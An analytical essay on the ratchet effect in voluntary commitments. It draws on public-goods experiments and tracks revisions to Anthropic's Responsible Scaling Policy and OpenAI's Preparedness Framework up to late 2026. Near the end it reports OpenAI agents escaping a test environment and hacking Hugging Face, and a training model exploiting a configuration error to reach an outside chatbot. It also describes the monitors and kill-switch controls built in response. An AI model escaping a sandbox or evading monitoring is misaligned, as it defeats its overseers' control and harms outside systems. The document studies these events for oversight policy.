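In *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, Cardella and Depew (2018) had people do real work for piece-rate pay instead of picking effort levels from a list. Workers restricted their output when the experimenters judged each person's productivity separately, but almost stopped doing so when the experimenters judged the group as a whole. In the working-paper version, Depew and Cardella attribute this to free-riding, because a worker who slows down bears the whole loss of pay while everyone in the group shares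 the benefit of an easier target. Once the workers could communicate, they restricted their output again.

A regulator can therefore weaken the ratchet effect by basing next year's requirement on the industry average, because one developer's good performance then raises the requirement only slightly. The Japanese television rule, by contrast, let the best product set the standard for everyone. Using the average would not help if the developers agreed to hold back together. Such an agreement would be easier for them than for strangers in a laboratory experiment, because they are few and meet often.

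### Contributions that may only go up

Gallier and Sturm's 2021 journal article reports the experiment closest to a one-way rule. In 2019 they recruited 340 people in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of four. In each round, every player received 100 units of laboratory money and decided how much of it to put into a fund that benefited the whole group, keeping the rest. A selfish player would do best by contributing 15 units per round, but the group would do best if everyone contributed 90.

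Each group played under one of three rules. Under the first, players could contribute whatever they liked each round. Under the second, a non-regression rule, nobody could contribute less than in the previous round. Under the third, a progression duty, everyone had to contribute more each round. A game lasted five rounds, and each group played five games, starting from zero each time.

The results below are averages over all five games. A cooperation rate of 0 per cent means the selfish contribution of 15 units, and 100 per cent means the ideal of 90.

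| Rule | First round (%) | Last round (%) | All rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49 | 29 | 40 |
| No reductions | 11 | 32 | 22 |
| Must increase | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Under both one-way rules, contributions rose over time instead of falling. But players started so low that they only just caught up with the free-choice groups by the last round. Forcing players to increase their contributions did no better than forbidding reductions.

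Costs in this game are fixed and known, so the players had no reason to fear that k would rise. Standard theory predicts the same total from selfish players under all three rules. Gallier and Sturm think the players held back because they feared exploitation. Under free choice, someone who contributes 60 units and sees the others contribute 20 can cut back in the next round, but under a one-way rule they have to keep contributing at least 60 until the game ends.

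The players' later choices support this explanation. Under the two one-way rules, people who had contributed more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated less in the next than people who had not, by about 7 percentage points under one rule and 9 under the other. With free choice, the difference was less than 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. The effect faded in the later games, when most people had already become cautious.

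A company may therefore under-pledge because it fears that its own costs will rise, or that its rivals will do less while it can't respond. The exception for verified hardship in the example deals only with rising costs, while Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is about what rivals would do.

Gallier and Sturm apply their results to climate policy cautiously. Their players were identical and anonymous, did not negotiate, had no say in the rule and could not break it or leave. Governments differ widely, bargain for years and can withdraw. AI developers can also revise or abandon a voluntary policy, and they have reputations to protect. A player who contributed 20 units might have started higher if journalists were going to publish the figure.

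### Whether the low start always costs more than it gains

A later experiment confirmed the low start but not the overall loss. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, ran a simpler game online with 368 people recruited from the University of Cologne's student pool. Each unit contributed to the shared fund paid half a unit to each of the four group members, so the group received two units but the contributor lost half a unit net.

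With one decision per round, players contributed 20.9 of their 100 units in the first round under a no-reductions rule and 46.4 with free choice. By the fifth round, they contributed 35.6 units under the rule and only 11.1 without it. Average contributions over all five rounds were 28.7 units with the rule and 31.5 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The average might well have been higher under the rule if the game had lasted ten rounds, although players who expected a longer game might also have started lower.

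Gallier and colleagues also split each round into five smaller decisions, so players could see what the others had contributed before deciding whether to add more. This nearly doubled contributions, to 59.5 units with free choice and 58.4 under the one-way rule. A player could risk a few units first and stop if nobody followed.

Even in the free-choice version, players could not take back units they had already contributed in the same round, and adding small amounts this way worked well. Gallier and Sturm cite older experiments with similar results, by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001), in which players continuously updated their pledges during a round. Groups contributed more when they could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them.

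The timing of payment probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between the older and newer experiments. In Dorsey's game, only the pledge in force at the end of the round counted, so a player could start at zero and move up as others did without losing anything. In the games by Gallier and his colleagues, every round paid out, so each round with low contributions was a permanent loss to the group.

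AI developers could use this when they negotiate a joint set of safeguards. Each could make a small commitment, wait for the others to match it and then add more, with no right to go back. They would have to finish before releasing the models the safeguards are meant to cover. If they added commitments only at each yearly revision of a framework, they might release several generations of models under the weak early versions.

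### A minimum that binds everyone

In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the one-way rule by raising first contributions. Before the first round, each of the four players proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum. After the first round, nobody could reduce their contribution.

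When the minimum was binding, proposing a high figure carried little risk. A player who proposed 90 units while another proposed 30 had to contribute only 30. Proposing 10 would have lowered the minimum to 10 for everybody, including the people whose contributions benefited that player.

The average cooperation rate was 49.3 per cent with a binding minimum and 24.5 per cent with the one-way rule alone. The rate with a binding minimum was also about 11 points higher than with free choice, though this difference is less certain. These groups still fell far short of the ideal 100 per cent, because one cautious player was enough to keep the minimum low.

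Other groups chose a minimum in the same way but did not have to respect it. In the first of five games they did about as well as the groups with a binding minimum. Then some players contributed less than the agreed minimum, and the more generous ones responded by contributing less in the next game. By the last game, players on average started below the minimum they had just chosen. Over the whole experiment, the non-binding minimum did not clearly improve on the one-way rule alone.

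Alt and colleagues analyzed 464 participants, but almost half came from the 2019 experiment, so their comparison between the one-way rule and free choice does not independently confirm the earlier result. In the new online sessions alone, the one-way rule also lowered cooperation, but with only 19 new groups in the two conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. The finding about the binding minimum is based on 22 new groups.

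In the laboratory, the software enforced the minimum. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that sovereign states have no such enforcer. Companies that make voluntary promises don't have one either, though a government could impose a binding minimum on developers within its own territory. The voluntary Seoul commitments are closer to the version of the experiment with a non-binding minimum, in which cooperation began well and declined once some players fell short.

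### Promises that nobody has to keep

If binding promises make people cautious, one alternative is to make promises non-binding and rely on public criticism. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth 1 euro each. Every chip a student contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group.

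The group also faced a possible disaster in which every member would lose 20 euros. This was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, the risk fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. The students first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and finally contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

In three of the four versions, the students graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

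Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. The largest increase in contributions was 19 per cent, when students knew the grading would come at the end, and even that was only borderline statistically significant. In that version, the average risk of disaster was 62 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without grading. In every version, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge.

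People thus promised more than they delivered, the opposite mistake from those under a one-way rule. Some students who pledged a lot contributed a lot, while others contributed very little. When the grading came at the end, students gave worse grades to people who had pledged more than to others who had contributed the same amount, because high pledges often went unmet.

Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a one-way rule, and their game ended after one set of pledges. Over several years, a company that repeatedly missed its safety promises might lose customers' trust or invite regulation, which would give criticism more force than a bad grade from a fellow student. But critics would need to know what the company had done, whereas everyone in the laboratory saw every contribution.

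## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can track how Anthropic's promises change fairly closely, because the company logs each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy and usually gives a reason. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) runs to July 2026, and that version still appears to be in force in early December 2026.

Until 2026, Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 is for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests.

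The table lists the main changes. "Tighter" and "looser" compare the text with the previous version, whatever the effect on safety.

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three | Looser | The short interval made teams test often rather than thoroughly |
| 2.0 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Tighter | Progress could become too fast for the company to assess the risks |
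| 2.0 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt leads to more tests, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | At the levels first considered, this ability doesn't call for ASL-3 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels, so the promise added complexity |
| 2.1 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clarifies when a model needs more than ASL-3 |
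| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers is likelier |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Looser | If one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports and a public Roadmap of safety goals | Tighter | More transparency and accountability |
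| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated research | Unclear | The old wording was ambiguous |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Tighter | None in the changelog |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | The new wording fits the threat better |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |
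| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report | Tighter | None, but its previous report already did this |

The table lists six changes that loosened the policy and five that tightened it, but the count means little because dropping the pause promise matters more than most of the other changes combined.

It is unclear, for example, whether Anthropic loosened its threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, the threshold depended on AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The second would probably happen sooner, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified progress. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) says that this did not significantly change the substance. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met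 if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady because something else is slowing it down. Both times, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. If it had meant this all along, it didn't loosen the threshold, but outsiders can't check what it meant.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has been able to call for an outside review of a Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the trustees can object to a weaker version, but the policy gives them no veto.

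### Three smaller changes under the one-way rules

A strict measure-level rule would have blocked the longer testing interval, the exclusion of insiders and the smaller readership for unredacted reports, because each weakened a specific requirement. An outcome-level rule and the social rights law checklist for justified steps backwards would each give more mixed results.

Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months after reporting that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that the extra time had improved them. An outcome-level rule would allow this change if one thorough round finds at least as many dangerous abilities as two hurried ones. That is plausible, but the company's explanation does not compare the two. A model that became dangerous just after a test could also go unnoticed for almost six months. The company limited this risk by requiring an earlier test whenever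 a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and training efficiency, grows fourfold.

The longer interval does poorly on the checklist's question about alternatives. Anthropic could have kept short tests every three months and added a thorough one every six, or given itself a one-week grace period, but it discussed neither option in its explanation.

Version 2.2 narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It now excludes all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated ones. Its outcome-level argument is that the main danger at this level is large numbers of people using a model without filters, which Anthropic thinks is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past the filters) than through theft. It adds that few employees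 could steal a model. That makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because one thief could post the weights online, where anyone could run the model without filters.

The timing also raises doubts, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. The company may have removed the requirement because it had finally studied it closely, or because it couldn't meet it. An independent reviewer of the kind the checklist calls for could have determined the reason.

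Restricting access to the unredacted Risk Reports could make Anthropic safer, since any reader could leak them. But employees also act as a check on management. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a sufficiently capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Management can decide that the public version is complete enough, and the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if that decision is wrong. An objection is less likely with fewer readers, especially if management chooses them. The policy doesn't say who chooses. The change does meet one item on the checklist because it sets a clear minimum of 200 readers, but that minimum doesn't rise as the company grows.

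### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it promises to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, it promises to work on ambitious security projects, log and monitor all its critical AI development, test whether its models behave as intended, and publish the findings. Anthropic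 could do all of this without being able to make the strong argument, and in most circumstances the policy would still let it continue training.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up a promise about future models. It still promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

Version 3.0 complies with a measure-level rule that protects only safeguards in use, but breaches one that also protects promised safeguards. The Belgian judges in the Brussels car case protected a promised improvement, while the EPA argues against doing so in the PFAS dispute. Unlike the promise in Brussels, Anthropic's had no fixed date, and it would have required a pause only if a model became dangerous enough and the safeguards weren't ready. That point may have been close. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote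 that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research.

Under an outcome-level rule, whether removing the duty to stop is a regression depends on whose risk counts. The risk from Anthropic's own models is probably higher without that duty. Anthropic prefers to count the risk from all developers combined, which it says could rise if it paused alone. Nobody can measure that total well, and any estimate depends on guesses about how rivals would respond to a pause. A company that can choose which outcome to protect could defend almost any change this way.

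Version 3.0 does worst on the checklist's question about alternatives. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The old policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, so the company could have kept its promise and used that exception once a careless rival appeared. Anthropic could reply that a crisis is a bad time to rewrite a safety policy, and that the public might see a sudden exception as an excuse. Even so, a court like Latvia's would probably have asked why the narrower option was not enough.

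The revision does better on other items. It keeps ASL-3 as an essential minimum, and a duty to delay applies again if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. But no independent reviewer had the power to block or delay the revision.

### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had never bound itself, because it could always revise the policy and had said so in the text. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and he accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

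He also says he would have sought a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to condemn any loosening. This fits the model of a company bound by its own promise, since nobody knew then what securing the 2026 models would cost.

His other main argument is that thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements distort risk assessment. If a company has to stop training once it concludes that a model is dangerous, the people assessing the model are under pressure to conclude that it isn't. The Soviet factory manager had a similar reason to hide what the factory could do.

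In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating research, but that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, much as crossing the threshold would have required. This was fairly easy because the requirement was only a written analysis. If crossing the threshold had required a long pause, the company would have had a strong reason to interpret the same doubtful evidence in its own favour.

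However, the distortion arises because the company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. An outside assessor with no stake in the next release would have less reason to favour a convenient answer. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports independent assessment at least as well as it supports a weaker promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it believes is right, and sees little in the policy that would force it to do otherwise. He thinks the most important commitments are the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement for senior approval of big advances. If he is right, the policy is informative to people who trust Anthropic's judgement, but it gives others little assurance.

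Williams and Freund are less critical, although they fear other companies will copy the retreat. They note that Anthropic now recommends to the industry some measures that it used to present as its own unilateral commitments, but they also describe the commitments it still keeps regardless of what competitors do.

Karnofsky's point about the 2023 policy is a good reason to allow some revisions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to make this one in February 2026, before any rival's actions had forced it to. If readers learn to treat each promise as provisional, the next ambitious promise will gain the company less trust, so it will have less reason to make one.

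### One-way clauses in the current policy

Version 3.4 contains several weak one-way rules. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it developed to block requests for such help. This is a standstill, so Anthropic may build better filters and later return to the original strength. But its promise of "equally or more robust measures over time" reads more like non-regression. In its Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) adds another baseline by promising protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026.

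None of these promises guarantees a level of safety. Anthropic says it can't guarantee how effective its defences will be, because attackers adapt. If jailbreaks improve and the filters stay the same, more attacks will succeed without any breach of the policy.

A less prominent clause covers all the safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep them as described or report noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This is close to a non-regression rule for outcomes, since each Risk Report sets a new baseline. As in Belgian law, the word "significantly" leaves room for a series of small reductions in protection.

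The promises about competitors apply mainly to models the policy calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has developed or is about to develop such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
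- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that kind of argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. It does not have to delay a model to do so.

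These promises address the fear of exploitation that made players cautious in the Magdeburg experiment, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait while a careless rival catches up. But a single careless rival close behind removes both duties to delay, and competition is likely to be most dangerous in that case. Competitors also hold most of the required evidence, so Anthropic will often be unable to tell whether a duty applies.

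### The Roadmap's record in 2026

The Roadmap sets dated goals for security, misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, but promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. The promise doesn't cover lowering a goal for other reasons.

By October 2026, Anthropic had removed or rescheduled six goals, or parts of goals, in the Roadmap. The table is based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

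| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March, no follow-up goal |
| Initial study of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly done |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete as of 8 July, according to Anthropic |
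| Checks that Claude follows its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
| Internal search for jailbreaks that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic postponed the security study ten days before it was due, to put more resources into a wider effort to strengthen security. This doesn't breach the Roadmap promise, since the company changed its priorities and didn't claim that the work was impossible. But a company struggling with a goal can nearly always find something more urgent to do.

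The postponed project seems to have proved useful. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had left out matching physical security controls, again in favour of other work.

The alignment goal is a harder case. Claude's Constitution is a public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to keep the document up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and test its models' behaviour. The testing was to include deliberately misaligned models, to see whether the tests would catch them. Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" and said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals are most effective.

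Anthropic had met much of the goal. It stopped the routine check of training data because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That is a reasonable argument about outcomes, but a check for rare problems could be worth running even if it found nothing for a long time. The company also admits that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, but doesn't say why. Of the changes so far, this one comes closest to breaking the promise, because an outsider can't rule out that Anthropic lowered the goal after failing to reach it. Anthropic still promises in the policy to run systematic alignment tests for models that automate research.

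An earlier edit to the same goal made it slightly easier to meet. Anthropic had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, so the public and internal versions can now differ for longer.

Anthropic's best result was the goal it met early. It built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with outside testers who had competed for rewards. Both worked on eight questions about biological weapons, each against three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and it took one or two days where the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself. It then removed the goal as complete, whereas a non-regression rule would have made the new level a minimum.

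The company publishes its old goals, with their original dates, next to its reasons for changing them. Without these, outsiders could not check the record and see that the study was late or that one goal was met early.

### The research threshold and the training delay

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, an amended prospectus for the company's share sale. Anthropic based the determination on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold.

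The determination activates the plans the policy sets out for this threshold, and some of those plans were not ready. For instance, the Roadmap's goal of recording and monitoring all critical AI development has a target date of 1 January 2027. In May, Anthropic had thought its systems might reach this level as soon as early 2027 and expected to achieve most of its goals by then.

It is less clear whether the determination triggers the duties attached to "highly capable" models. The policy applies that label to a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but the company's November conclusion covered future models and excluded its newest released one. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model. The promise about having a lead also applies to a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could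 take effect sooner.

The episode partly supports Karnofsky's view that companies are more candid about crossing a threshold when doing so requires less of them. Under a policy that required a pause, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for a model that clearly crossed the threshold. Instead it announced the result early, based on a forecast. But the announcement may still have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

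METR had access to confidential data, but readers can't fully check its work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but said the details could have shown rivals how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

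On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS), and Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

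The policy probably didn't require Anthropic to delay training. Amodei says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The company did more than it had promised, much as India charges lower tariffs than its WTO ceilings allow. This suggests that dropping the pause promise did not make Anthropic unwilling to slow down. But outsiders can't rely on voluntary delays, and may be even less able to now that the company has public shareholders. Its shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

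Amodei hopes to formalise some of the new measures over time, but an earlier promise gives some reason for caution. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. It has begun doing so, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says AI developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

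Another of the new measures looks like a deliberately low first commitment. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model in research on improving future models. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, and he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait later.

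## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and could continue developing it only if they held the risk at high or below. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) keeps only the top two grades. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI said it would halt development of Critical models until it had specified the safeguards for that grade.

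The table lists other changes. "Looser" and "tighter" refer to the wording, whatever the effect on safety.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of the four categories | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Testing during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | At a checkpoint OpenAI chooses, if it forecasts a severe risk before release | Looser |
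| Outside checks | Independent auditors check test results and safeguards, at intervals OpenAI sets | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants this and it is feasible | Looser |
| Models that can survive and copy themselves without help | Critical | A research topic with no threshold | Looser |
| Models that let anyone make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Looser |
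| Models that find and exploit unknown software flaws by themselves | Critical if they can do it in all software | Critical if they can do it in many well-protected systems | Tighter |
| Agents used only inside OpenAI | No separate rule | Covered if they substantially advance the frontier | Tighter |
| Careless rivals | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Looser |

If a model's effective compute grows eightfold during training, the 2023 rule calls for about three rounds of tests along the way, while under the 2025 rule there may be none until the model is ready for release. OpenAI explained that it relies more on automated tests because it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep up. An outcome-level rule might allow this change, but outsiders would need to see how often the automated tests miss something that the slower ones would catch.

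### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI considered high persuasiveness a reason to hold back a model's release. Its Critical grade was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, an ability OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

The 2025 framework covers only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI cited this definition when it said that persuasion no longer qualified. The 2023 text defined catastrophic risk in much the same way and still included persuasion, so the main change was in OpenAI's view of whether persuasion could do that much harm. The newer view has some merit, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and have no obvious dollar cost.

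OpenAI now handles persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. These measures address what users do with a model after release, whereas the old rule could have stopped the release. The revised framework doesn't compare the two approaches, so readers can't tell from it whether protection has fallen.

OpenAI has since returned to part of the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI currently estimates probability and severity under it only for the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

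### The clause about careless rivals

Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework deals with another developer that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
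- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

This is a retrogression test in form, since OpenAI needs a specific reason and has to meet conditions. The argument for it is also reasonable. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and a rival's equally capable model stops only 20. People who want a weapon will use the rival's model, so OpenAI might weaken its filters without adding much to the total danger.

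The argument is much weaker for accidents. If OpenAI's own model escapes its controls and attacks a hospital's computers, a rival's careless release doesn't reduce the harm. The clause still covers every safeguard in the area, including those against a model that misbehaves on its own.

On the checklist from social rights law, the clause does best at giving reasons. An outsider can often see that a rival has released a weakly protected model, and critics know from the public acknowledgement when to look. But OpenAI doesn't have to study alternatives or consult anyone, and it doesn't have to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves its own. The essential minimum also depends on the rival. In the example, the third condition allows anything better than 20 requests in 100, so only OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk prevents a large cut in safeguards. If every developer had this clause,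 they could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the most careless developer.

OpenAI can make the adjustment without outside approval. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outsider has the power to question OpenAI as a Latvian court could question the Latvian government about what the lenders had really demanded.

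The framework also offers an easier route to weaker safeguards. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and their safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, and the three conditions would arguably not apply. OpenAI should have to meet those conditions whenever a rival's conduct affects the decision.

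### Tightening after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Weeks later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a separate model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August, it announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

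The new safeguard that needs the most computing power is a monitoring system that checks every token, or fragment of text, a model processes. It is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its existing Sol model. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of Astra with tools.

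Monitoring seems to have helped soon afterwards. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitor, another AI model that watches the one in training, caught this. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

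In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved *safety case* (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

On 18 November OpenAI set out rules for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage:

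| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet access during frontier training, plus monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | The model's own good behaviour, system controls, and monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own good behaviour, system controls, and monitoring in most settings |

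OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. The requirements are less firm about who checks the company's judgement, because its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group but do not have to be.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and Kumari still described the framework as it stood in 2025 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published on 16 November.

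The delay matters because the 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it. The company had by then set stronger safeguards for such models, so it may well have met the requirement to specify them before continuing, but it specified them outside the framework, which is supposed to contain its rules.

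For now, a non-regression rule that covered only OpenAI's framework would not protect the monitoring, the safety cases or the internet ban, because OpenAI could withdraw all of them without amending the framework.

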